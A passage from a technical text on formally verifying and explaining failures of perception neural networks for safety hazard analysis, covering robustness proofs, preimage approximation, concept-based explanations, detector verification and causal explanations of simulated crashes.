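To verify the network under brightness changes, they added a layer in front of it with one extra input for the brightness change b. The verifier then only has to vary b. If the verifier may also vary the pixels by up to ε, the same construction covers noise and brightness together.

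Each image has a grid of 30 cells, one for each combination of five noise limits and six brightness limits. Larger limits include all the changes that smaller ones allow, so many cells don't need a query. The program starts with the largest noise limit and the smallest brightness limit. If it finds a counterexample, all larger brightness limits at that noise limit have one too, and it moves to the next lower noise limit. If it finds a proof, all lower noise limits at that brightness limit are safe, and it moves to the next higher brightness limit. This traces the boundary between safe and unsafe cells with about 10 queries instead of 30, unless the verifier times out. The method settled 59% of the noise and brightness questions without running the verifier, and a halving search did the same for 62% of the contrast questions.

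Noise did by far the most harm. The shares below come from the study's counts for one kind of change at a time. For noise and brightness, they cover only the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

| Change | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
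| Brightness up to 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Contrast up to 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Contrast up to 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0% |

At equal limits, noise must be at least as harmful as a brightness change, because changing every pixel by the same amount is one of the patterns that noise allows. The verifier found counterexamples for 30% of images under noise of 0.05, but for only 13% under a brightness change ten times as large. It looks for the worst possible noise pattern, which random noise may hardly ever produce, so an ordinary noisy camera would not necessarily cause errors on 30% of images.

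Elboher and colleagues find it reassuring that the network is more robust to changes in brightness and contrast, which depend on unpredictable outdoor conditions. This is reasonable for moderate changes. However, their brightness formula doesn't cap pixel values, while a camera records everything above its maximum as plain white. The proofs therefore don't cover the washed-out patches of a badly overexposed image, where glare is most likely to hide an object.

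### Entering the result in the hazard table

The runway results can't go directly into a hazard table because the study counted every misclassification, whether or not it was dangerous. Mistaking a vehicle for an aircraft may matter little if the pilot gets a warning either way, but labelling a person "negative" means no warning. To get a usable table entry, the engineer would keep only the images that show people and use the verifier to check whether "negative" can score at least as high as "person".

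For the tunnel vehicle, an engineer might start with 200 images of obstacles that the network recognises and let the brightness fall by up to 0.3, as it could if the vehicle's lamp were dirty. The line could read as follows, with invented results.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Classifier error | Obstacle present, output "clear" |
| State of the system | Vehicle moves towards an undetected obstacle |
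| Consequence | Collision: severe |
| Input region | 200 recorded images, each darkened by up to 0.3 |
| Result | 184 proved safe, 11 with a counterexample, 5 undecided |
| Evidence | The 11 failing images, with the change in brightness for each |
| Action | Set a limit for lamp dirt; treat the 5 undecided images as possible failures |

Someone should check that the obstacle is still visible in the darkened images before accepting the 11 counterexamples. If the obstacle isn't visible in an image, that image falls under the separate requirement to slow down or stop. For each of the other images, the engineer can repeatedly halve the brightness range to find the largest change that the verifier can still prove safe. If the lowest of these limits is 0.2, the maintenance crew should clean the lamp before dirt darkens the image by that much, leaving some margin for obstacles that look different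 from the 200 in the test.

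## From single failures to a description of the failing inputs

A sufficient explanation can cover many inputs, but it comes from a single failure, and other failures may have other causes. Explaining the failure on the fallen rock in the tunnel gave two rules, {glare, low contrast} and {glare, still}, but the classifier also misses obstacles that match neither.

### Coverage

In the four-feature example, all 16 inputs describe a real obstacle, so the engineer can count the misses, of which there are eight. In glare, the classifier misses seven of the eight possible obstacles, because only a large, moving, high-contrast one reaches the required score of 1. Without glare, it misses only the small, still, low-contrast obstacle.

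Each of the two rules covers four misses, and two misses are covered by both, so together the rules cover six. One of the remaining two is a small, moving, high-contrast obstacle in glare, which scores 2 + 2 + 0 − 4 = 0. Its only sufficient explanation is {glare, small}. The other is the miss without glare, and its only sufficient explanation is {low contrast, still, small}. Glare isn't in this set because the classifier misses such an obstacle with or without glare.

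| Rule | Misses it covers | Misses no earlier rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, low contrast | 4 | 4 |
| Glare, still | 4 | 2 |
| Glare, small | 4 | 1 |
| Low contrast, still, small | 2 | 1 |

Coverage is the share of failing inputs that a set of explanations accounts for. Here it is 75% after two rules and 100% after four. The engineer can reach full coverage without listing all 16 inputs, because after each explanation the solver can search for a miss that matches none of the rules so far. Once the solver proves that no such miss exists, the rules cover every miss in the input region.

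However, counting every input once can mislead. Suppose glare occurs in only 4% of the situations the vehicle encounters, and each of the other features is present half the time, independently of the rest. Misses in glare then make up 0.04 · 7/8 = 3.5% of all situations, and misses without glare make up 0.96 · 1/8 = 12%. The first two rules still cover 75% of the failing inputs but only about a fifth of the misses that occur, while the last rule in the table covers about four-fifths of them.

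Coverage also depends on which failures the engineer counts. If a test drive produces 40 misses and the rules match 36 of them, coverage of the known failures is 90%. Coverage of all possible failures may be far lower, because the drive may not have included some of the conditions that cause them.

A description of failures can also be too broad and include inputs that the classifier handles correctly. This can happen with rules learned from examples, but not with sufficient explanations, because the solver has proved that every input matching the rule fails.

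The search for uncovered misses would make little progress on an image network. An explanation that fixes 200 pixels at their recorded values matches almost no other image, so the list of rules would keep growing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to describe many failing inputs at once.

### Approximating the set of failing inputs

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to them. *PREMAP* (2024) defines it within a bounded input region C. For a network f and a set of outputs O, the preimage is

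{x ∈ C : f(x) ∈ O}

To describe the tunnel vehicle's misses, the engineer would choose a region C of images that show an obstacle. O would contain all outputs in which "clear" scores at least as high as "obstacle".

Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still describes it as infeasible in general. Programs therefore compute either an under-approximation, which contains only inputs in the preimage, or an over-approximation, which contains every input in the preimage and possibly others.

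The first two rules for the tunnel classifier are an under-approximation of its misses. "Glare or small" is an over-approximation because it matches all eight misses but also four obstacles that the classifier detects. It is useful because it shows that the classifier never misses a large obstacle without glare.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended this approach to convolutional image networks. Their program, PREMAP2, builds an under-approximation as follows:

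1. It calculates a linear formula that never exceeds the network's margin for the chosen output. Wherever the formula is positive, the network is certain to produce that output.
2. It draws random inputs to estimate how much of the preimage this proven part covers.
3. If the estimate is below the target, usually 90%, it splits a ReLU neuron into its two cases and calculates a tighter formula for each.
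4. It continues with whichever part of the region has the largest gap between the preimage and the proven part.

The engineer can stop the program at any time and keep a valid result, because every input in the proven part produces the chosen output. The coverage figure, however, is only an estimate from samples. With 2,000 samples, its confidence interval was less than one percentage point wide in most tests.

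Björklund and colleagues tested the program on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They let a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels take any colours, as if a sticker covered it, and kept the rest of the image fixed, so at most 108 of the 3,072 colour values could vary. For traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached the 90% target within ten minutes in 85% of cases on a fully connected network and 70% on a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for the original PREMAP.

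These preimages belonged to the correct class, so they describe safe patches. Suppose 99% of all patches leave the output correct and the program proves 90% of those safe. It has then proved 89.1% of all patches safe. The remaining 10.9% include all the dangerous patches and about ten times as many harmless ones.

The engineer could instead approximate the preimage of the dangerous class, but PREMAP2 uses random samples to choose where to search, and it can skip any part of the region where no sample falls in the preimage. If one patch in 100,000 makes the network misread a sign, a few thousand random patches will probably not include one that does. An ordinary verifier is better suited to rare failures because it searches for a counterexample directly.

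One of Björklund and colleagues' regions resembles glare more closely than most in this field. They placed a triangular sunbeam over a stop sign and let each pixel inside it take any value between its recorded brightness and white. The region also includes patterns that no sunbeam would produce, such as a chequerboard. PREMAP2 can give realistic inputs more weight in its volume estimates, which makes the estimates more relevant to real driving but doesn't change what the program has proved.

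### Bounding the share of inputs that fail

Sometimes the engineer mainly needs to know how large the set of failures is, for instance to choose between two networks that both have counterexamples. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in a region that violate a requirement. For the four-feature classifier it is 8/16, or 50%.

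The exact method uses a verifier to check whether the region contains a failing input and whether it contains a correct one. If it contains both, the program cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. It continues until every piece contains only failing inputs or only correct ones, then adds up the failing pieces. This took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

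CountingProVe estimates the failure rate from small pieces of the region. It samples some failing inputs, cuts the region at their median so that roughly half the failures lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, which the program multiplies by 2ˢ to account for the discarded halves. It repeats this 350 times, lowers each estimate slightly, and keeps the lowest. The result is a correct lower bound with at least 99% probability, however unevenly the cuts divided the failures. Applying the same procedure to the correct inputs gives an upper bound.

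For a network whose exact violation rate was 20.8%, CountingProVe gave a range of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes. It took five hours for a network with ten inputs. CountingProVe was also tested on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each. One requirement covers an intruder that is distant and much slower than the aircraft, and 34 of the networks violate it. For one of them, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.4% and 5.2%, whereas a standard verifier would have returned a single counterexample.

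The violation rate weights all inputs equally. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the probability of failure, assuming that inputs follow a known normal distribution. The program divides the region into boxes and uses bound propagation to prove each box safe or unsafe. If the safe boxes hold 97% of the probability and the unsafe ones 1%, the probability of failure is between 1% and 3%. The program keeps splitting the undecided box that holds the most probability until this range is as narrow as the engineer wants.

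Unlike CountingProVe's range, this one is certain if the assumed distribution is right. Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, which again have few inputs. Boxes are impractical for images because too many are needed as the number of pixels grows. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits neurons instead, and its tests included networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Wang and Tsiotras proved that, for ReLU networks, the program certifies only true statements and eventually certifies all of them.

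A probability of this kind could connect a proof to a tolerable error rate, but only if the engineer knows how the disturbance is distributed. A normal distribution is a fair model of noise in a camera sensor, but nobody has a comparable formula for how light from a low sun falls on a rock.

### Descriptions short enough to use

An engineer also has to be able to read the description. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accept a small error in exchange for fewer boxes. Their program, RF-ProVe, trains many shallow decision trees on sampled inputs and collects the boxes in which every sample led to the chosen output. It then tests each box with enough samples to meet the condition

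n ≥ ln δ / ln R

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this means 1,379 samples. The program accepts the box if all of them lead to the chosen output. A box in which fewer than 99.5% of the inputs do so has at most a 0.1% chance of being accepted. That limit applies to each box separately, so a run that tests hundreds of boxes has a higher chance of accepting at least one bad box.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Wrongly included | Seconds |
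|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Aerospace control | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Aerospace control | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On the second task, 136 boxes with a few wrong inputs are probably more useful for finding a pattern than 1,002 perfect ones. A few wrongly included inputs also hardly matter when the boxes are used to forbid the vehicle from operating in certain conditions. The missing 10% matter more, since the vehicle could still fail there.

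If the classifier takes a few measurements as input, the engineer might also choose a model whose preimages are easy to calculate. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) build a model from components that each have a centre in the input space. A component's value rises with distance from its centre, and the model outputs the lowest component value. The inputs whose output is below a chosen level form a union of ellipsoids, one around each centre where the component's value is below that level.

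Suppose such a model estimates the tunnel classifier's margin for "obstacle", so that a value of 0 or less means a miss. If a component has the value −1 + 4d at distance d from its centre, every input within a distance of 0.25 is a miss. A list of all the centres and their distances describes all the model's misses. Hess and Feuerriegel point out that "exact" refers to the learned model, not the process it imitates. As with the additive model, the vehicle would have to use this model itself.

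Pixels are still hard to interpret, and an engineer would rather have a rule about fog or shadow. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues left image datasets out of their tests partly because boxes of pixel values mean so little in a safety analysis.

### Concepts in place of pixels

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) replace pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They divide a network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of embeddings. Erasing a concept means removing the embedding's component in that direction.

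A concept-based sufficient explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, when kept, preserves the output no matter which other concepts the program erases. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the output. For some correctly classified ships, {harbour} was a sufficient explanation. This isn't an error, but it gives a safety engineer an obvious reason to test whether the network still recognises a ship on the open sea.

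Canizales and colleagues find the directions with CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They write several dozen captions for each concept, such as "a blurry photo of a harbour", and average their CLIP embeddings. One linear formula converts the examined network's embeddings into CLIP's, and another converts them back after the erasure.

They compare three ways of erasing a concept. Their own looks for the smallest change to the embedding that removes the concept and leaves the strengths of all others alone. If the concept's direction c has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the new embedding is

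r = z − (c · z)c

where z is the old embedding and c · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Real concepts overlap, so the full formula also corrects for the angles between them.

The next step combines the explanations of many images. Canizales and colleagues collect all images with the same error, for instance trucks that the network fails to recognise, and count how many of these images each explanation applies to. They then pick a few explanations that together apply to as many of the images as possible. This is coverage as defined for the tunnel rules, here measured as a share of the recorded errors.

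They tested five networks (CLIP itself, two versions of ResNet18 and two of VGG19) on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. Each network had a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts. They report results in most detail for four sets of images, two of which consist of misclassified images. For each set, at least one erasure method covered every image with five or fewer explanations, and the other methods usually needed no more than ten. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones did.

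For a hazard analysis, five short rules are far better than thousands of pixel sets. But the 100% covers only images whose output changed when Canizales and colleagues erased every concept in the vocabulary. If a network misses trucks because of something that no concept describes, those trucks are left out of the total.

The guarantee is also weaker than for pixels, for three reasons. The first is that a concept direction, such as the one labelled "smoke", is only CLIP's version of that concept, converted by an imperfect formula. In one check on VGG19, converting an embedding to CLIP's space and back reduced the measured strength of a concept from 0.99 to 0.44, although nothing had been erased. Some common explanations also make little sense in words. For images of lakes and seas that CLIP misclassified as forest, one of the five most widely applicable explanations was {smoke, rat, duck}.

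Explanations for the same images also differ with the erasure method, and none of the three methods was best throughout. One changed VGG19's outputs so often, even when it erased nothing, that Canizales and colleagues stopped using it for the VGG19 networks. An embedding with "fog" erased may also not correspond to any image that a camera could record.

The third reason is an assumption called monotonicity: if the network still gives its original output after some concepts are erased, restoring any of them won't change that output. With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to erase, too many to test. The program tests only the one that erases everything outside the explanation. If the assumption holds, this single run of the network is enough to establish that the concepts in the explanation are sufficient.

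Canizales and colleagues checked the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts one at a time. The output stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the set of images. The lowest rate was for rivers that a ResNet18 network mistook for annual crops. Restoring other concepts changed that output almost half the time, so a sufficient explanation of the error is only a hypothesis.

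Contrastive explanations depend less on monotonicity. One run of the network can confirm that erasing {fog} changes the output, with no assumption about other combinations. Canizales and colleagues prove that their simplified definition of a contrastive explanation is correct without monotonicity. A program that shrinks a large set by removing one concept at a time can still overlook a smaller set. Canizales and colleagues avoided this by searching upwards from single concepts, but they stopped at sets of two to save time.

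### Clusters of failures and rules from a simulator

Safety engineers also work in the opposite direction, starting with a set of failing images and looking for what they have in common. They usually do this by eye, which is slow and makes it easy to miss a cause that involves two conditions at once. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) describes two programs that automate much of the work.

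The earlier program, HUDD, groups the failing images. It works backward from the network's output and scores each neuron by how much it contributed, producing a heatmap for every layer. It then clusters images with similar heatmaps, on the theory that similar causes of failure produce similar activity in the network. HUDD repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Deep layers can work better than the pixels because they may already have filtered out the background.

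An engineer still has to look at each cluster and guess the cause. If all the drivers in a cluster have their heads turned left, the engineer may not notice that the light also comes from a particular angle. The second program, SEDE, is meant to find such conditions. It needs a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the angles of the head and the lamp, and works on one cluster at a time:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, looks for simulated images that belong to the cluster but differ from one another as much as possible.
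2. A second search looks for images in the cluster that the network gets wrong.
3. A third search looks for similar images that the network gets right.
4. A rule-learning program compares the simulator settings of the two groups and produces conditions that separate them.

The variety in the first step keeps coincidental features out of the rule. If every simulated driver had blue eyes, for example, the rule might include eye colour. The correctly handled images in the third step serve a similar purpose, because a condition that also holds for them can't be the whole cause.

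A rule might be that the network misjudges the driver's gaze when the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle is above 45 degrees. This is almost exactly the triggering condition the hazard analysis needs. The engineer can estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far in such light, and can use the rule to generate new training images.

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on networks that estimate head pose and locate points on the face. The networks came from IEE Sensing, a supplier of sensors for car interiors. Accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the conditions that the rules described. Retraining with images generated from the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

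These results are all measurements, so some images that match a rule may be classified correctly, and failures outside the clusters may have gone unnoticed. SEDE also assumes that all images in a cluster share one cause, and that the cause found in simulated images is the same in real ones. Even so, its rules are probably more useful for a first draft of the hazard analysis than a proof about the brightness of 200 pixels.

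### Where failures begin

To set a limit for the operating domain, the engineer has to know at what point a condition becomes dangerous. Hazard-boundary search looks for a safe case and an unsafe case that are close together, and narrows the gap between them. When several conditions vary at once, the points where danger begins form a surface, and the search algorithm has to spread its tests along it.

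On a glare scale from 0 to 1, the tunnel classifier misses every low-contrast obstacle when glare is above 0.5. If the obstacle is also small, its score is at most 2 − 4·glare, so the classifier misses it whenever glare is above 0.25. An engineer who had tested only large, moving obstacles might set the glare limit at 0.5, twice the limit for small ones.

The hazard boundary can differ from the boundary of the classifier's failures. Missing an obstacle in one frame at 100 metres does no harm if the classifier detects it in the next frame and the vehicle can still stop. A search for the hazard boundary therefore has to vary speed and distance as well as glare, and simulate the vehicle's response.

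A search based on tests can also miss an isolated patch of failures on the safe side, as DeepCert's halving search did with the truck in light haze. Li and colleagues' boxes are a stricter alternative for networks with few inputs. Their method also concentrates samples near the boundary, but a verifier then checks every box. When the program stops, the boxes it could not prove safe or unsafe enclose the boundary within the region examined.

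The two approaches can work together. For the tunnel vehicle, a simulator search might suggest that misses start at a haze level of 0.4 for small rocks. The engineer could then use a verifier to try to prove that the network detects the small rocks in recorded images at every haze level up to 0.3. If the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.1, the rule from the simulator is incomplete, and the engineer has a new failure to explain.

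## Explaining failures of detectors and of whole systems

The tunnel vehicle's classifier is enough if the vehicle stops for every obstacle. If the vehicle should stop for a rock on the track but only slow down for one beside the track, it needs a detector, which also marks each object's position with a box.

### How a detector can fail

A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there or put the box in the wrong place. To tell these failures apart, engineers compare the predicted box with the true one by their intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, give an example in which the predicted box has an area of 6, the true box 9 and the overlap 1. The total area is 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, so the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07.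 If the engineer requires at least 0.5, a common limit, the object counts as missed and the predicted box as a false object.

| Failure | Effect on the tunnel vehicle | What a verifier must prove to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Moves towards an undetected rock | In every image in the region, at least one box with a high enough score covers the rock |
| False object | Stops without cause | In no image does a box with a high enough score appear where there is nothing |
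| Misplaced box | Treats a rock on the track as if it lay beside it | The IoU with the true box never falls below the limit |

Misses are hard to rule out because different boxes can cover the rock in different images. Suppose box A covers it in the darker half of the region and box B in the brighter half. The detector never misses the rock, but the verifier can't prove this by examining A or B alone. Even a small detector may produce hundreds of candidate boxes. To find a sufficient explanation of a miss, the verifier has to prove that every box fails on every image in the region, because of a low score, a wrong class or too little overlap.

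To rule out false objects, the verifier must compute an upper bound on the score of every candidate box in the empty parts of the image. One loose bound among hundreds is enough to make the result "unknown".

Misplaced boxes are difficult for verifiers, which work best with linear formulas, because the IoU involves products of coordinates and a division. The IoU also ignores the direction of the error. If a box 10 pixels wide is 3 pixels too far to the left or right, the IoU is 7/13, or 0.54. An error towards the wall might make the vehicle treat the rock as lying beside the track, so the engineer may need a separate limit for that edge of the box.

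Detectors usually find the same object several times, and a later step called non-maximum suppression discards the duplicates. *Daedalus* (2019) describes the usual procedure. For each class, the software keeps the box with the highest score and discards every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit. It then repeats this with the remaining boxes.

Non-maximum suppression can cause a miss by itself. If one worker stands partly behind another and their boxes have an IoU of 0.6, a limit of 0.5 removes one of the boxes. A limit above 0.6 would keep both, but it would also keep more duplicates. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, describe this as a forced compromise between finding every object and avoiding false detections.

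Verification is difficult because the result depends on the order of the scores. Suppose two overlapping boxes have scores of 0.81 and 0.80. The first matches the rock with an IoU of 0.7, the second with only 0.4. A tiny change in the image can reverse the order, and the software then discards the first box. 845 candidate boxes form 356,590 pairs, and the verifier may have to work out which box could eliminate the other in many of these pairs.

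### What verifiers have proved about detectors

Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, studied the case where a detector puts its box in the wrong place. An ordinary verifier first calculates a range for each edge of the predicted box. Their program then calculates the lowest IoU (intersection over union, a measure of overlap with the true box) that these ranges allow.

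Simple interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on intersection over union (IoU). Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box matches it, except that its left edge may lie up to 2 pixels too far to the right. The predicted area and the overlap then both lie between 80 and 100. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest overlap with the largest predicted area and gets a lower bound of 80 / (100 + 100 − 80) = 0.67. But when the overlap is 80, the predicted area is also 80, so the lowest possible IoU is 80/100 = 0.8.

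Cohen and colleagues calculate the exact minimum intersection over union (IoU). For a fixed true box, the IoU rises whenever an edge of the predicted box moves towards its true position. The worst box therefore has each edge at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check. *COMMIT* (2024) extends IoU bounds to three-dimensional boxes in systems that combine several sensors. It divides the smallest possible overlap by the largest possible union, so its bound is valid but can be loose in the same way as one from interval arithmetic.

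They tested the exact method on a network that locates a runway in synthetic images of an approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport. The table gives the share of images for which the program proved an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Change to the image | Interval arithmetic | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 25% | 97% |
| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0% | 28% |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 78% | 94% |
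| Brightness up to 0.008 | 11% | 67% |

These changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is about a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A failed proof doesn't mean that the detector fails, because the verifier calculates each edge's range separately and the worst values may never occur together in one image.

The network also outputs only one box, without a score or class, so the proofs don't cover missed objects, false objects or duplicates. They can still help find weak points along an approach. For a brightness change of only 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in an image taken far from the runway. Cohen and colleagues leave open the questions of how far away the detection should be stable and how much overlap is enough. A hazard analysis could answer both questions, since the answers depend on when the aircraft first relies on the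 box.

It has become easier to verify whether a small detector can miss an object. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes 52-by-52-pixel images and outputs 845 candidate boxes. The requirement was that at least one box still finds the object with enough confidence after any change to the image within a set limit. The best verifier proved this in 66 of 72 cases and left the other six undecided. On a second YOLO benchmark, four verifiers settled all 39 cases, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. The proofs for the reduced YOLOv2 cover only the network's raw output, not the step that discards duplicate boxes.

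*LipSSD* (2026) mentions another runway detector based on YOLOv2, which Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified on image sections of 128 by 128 pixels. According to the paper, formal verification can't yet handle large detectors.

Larger detectors can get statistical guarantees instead. *Detection as Regression* (2020) proposes median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. This gives bounds on the predicted box, which counts as certified if every box within those bounds overlaps the true box enough. According to *LipSSD*, the method took 2,000 runs per image, which is a problem for a moving vehicle. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector.

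*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the detector unchanged and covers non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections. The method estimates the range of each output under random changes to the image, then formally verifies that the object survives non-maximum suppression for all outputs in those ranges. If the ranges are too wide, it refines them. The method works for YOLO models of practical size. The verification step is a proof, but the ranges are estimates, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

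*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical guarantee for the position of the boxes that a detector draws around runways. Conformal prediction uses the detector's errors on labelled images to calculate a safety margin that is large enough in, for example, 95% of new cases. The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. An engineer could use the margin to decide how much space to leave around a detected rock, but it doesn't identify the images in which the box is wrong.

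Formal explanation lags behind verification. VeriX and its successors explain classifiers or networks that output a single number, and no comparable program seems to exist for detectors. The deletion algorithm could stay the same, because it only needs a yes-or-no query. For the reduced YOLOv2, an engineer could divide the image into 169 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and check, for each block, whether the detector still finds the rock if that block may vary along with those already allowed to vary. The blocks still fixed at the end would be enough to guarantee the detection, at least before duplicates are removed. Explaining a miss would take more work, because every query would have to cover all 845 boxes.

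### D-RISE and VX-CODE

Engineers therefore have to use saliency methods for a full-size detector, and these methods are less developed for detectors than for classifiers. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) still describes research on explaining detectors as limited.

D-RISE is a widely used method that needs no access to the network's weights. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras et al., 2024) describes how it generates its masks. It draws a coarse grid with randomly hidden cells, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. D-RISE then runs the detector on the masked image, compares the resulting boxes with the detection it is explaining and gives the mask the score of the best match. After repeating this with many masks, it assigns high importance to pixels that were usually visible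 when the score was high.

The score has to reflect both position and class. In the version that Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, adopt, it is

score = IoU × similarity of the class probabilities

A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a class similarity of 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. To investigate a miss, the engineer can set the target to the box the detector should have produced. The map then highlights the areas that help or hinder detection there.

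Andres and colleagues tested such methods in a workspace that people share with a robot arm and in an area where a robot assembles batteries. They found that masks shaped like the image's segments are a promising alternative to random grids when there is time for only a few masks.

D-RISE estimates each pixel's importance separately, so it can miss areas that matter only in combination. Yamauchi and colleagues designed VX-CODE to find such combinations. It divides the image into patches, hides them all, and then repeatedly reveals the patch that raises the score most, given the patches already visible. It can also start with the full image and repeatedly hide the patch that lowers the score most. Either way, it can test small groups of patches together, which takes longer but is less likely to miss a useful pair.

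One test compared VX-CODE and D-RISE on a detector deliberately trained on flawed data, in which 70% of the images had a square marker just outside the object's box. The detector learned to rely on both the object and the marker. For an aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both, while D-RISE highlighted only the marker.

Two of Yamauchi and colleagues' examples explain failures of an ordinary detector. The detector mistook a dog for a bird, and VX-CODE's map included the sky behind the dog. It also misplaced the box around a bicycle, apparently because of the person on or near it, whose face and legs VX-CODE highlighted. A safety engineer could turn the first map into a test by photographing dogs against the sky and against other backgrounds. The test is necessary because VX-CODE isn't guaranteed to find the best set of patches, and because the researchers measure the score with all other patches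 black or blurred. The chosen patches may have a different effect when the rest of the image is visible.

### Explaining a crash in a simulator

A detector's miss doesn't fully explain a collision, which also depends on how the rest of the vehicle responds. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) extended verification to a whole landing system by joining the network that controls the aircraft to a mathematical model of the camera's image from each position. Questions about the landing then become queries about one larger network. This approach needs a formula for the images, which is feasible for runway markings but hardly for a dusty tunnel.

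The alternative is to treat the whole system as a black box, run it in a simulator and change the scene. SEDE used a simulator to find conditions shared by many failures. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, explain one crash at a time. In their example, a neural network steers a car along a track with obstacles, and the car hits one of them. They define two kinds of explanation:

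- **A sufficient explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when it is alone on the track.
- **A necessary explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash.

Let V be the set of all obstacles, and let O(S) be 1 if a run with only the obstacles in S ends in the same crash, and 0 otherwise. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set S with O(S) = 1. A necessary explanation is a minimal set N with O(V \ N) = 0, where V \ N is the set of obstacles not in N.

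On one track, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent it, however, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation, although these two obstacles don't cause the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would obviously work too, but Yaacov and colleagues consider this uninteresting.

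The set {1, 3} shares an obstacle with each of the two sufficient explanations, just as contrastive explanations do for a classifier. This is not guaranteed in a simulation, because an extra obstacle can prevent a crash by changing the car's path. Removing some obstacles can therefore avoid the crash even when a complete sufficient explanation remains on the track, because other remaining obstacles divert the car. For this reason, Yaacov and colleagues hold that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other.

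### Finding a necessary explanation

With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 sets that the engineer could remove, and each test takes a simulation run. Yaacov and colleagues reduce the number of runs by first estimating which obstacles matter most:

1. The program removes 50 random sets of obstacles, one set per run, and records which removals prevent the crash.
2. It discards any successful set that contains a smaller successful one.
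3. It gives each obstacle a "responsibility" of 1 divided by the size of the smallest successful set that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 would each get 1/2 from {1, 3}. An obstacle in no successful set gets 0.
4. Starting from the full scene, it removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer occurs.
5. It searches the removed obstacles for a smaller set that is enough by itself.

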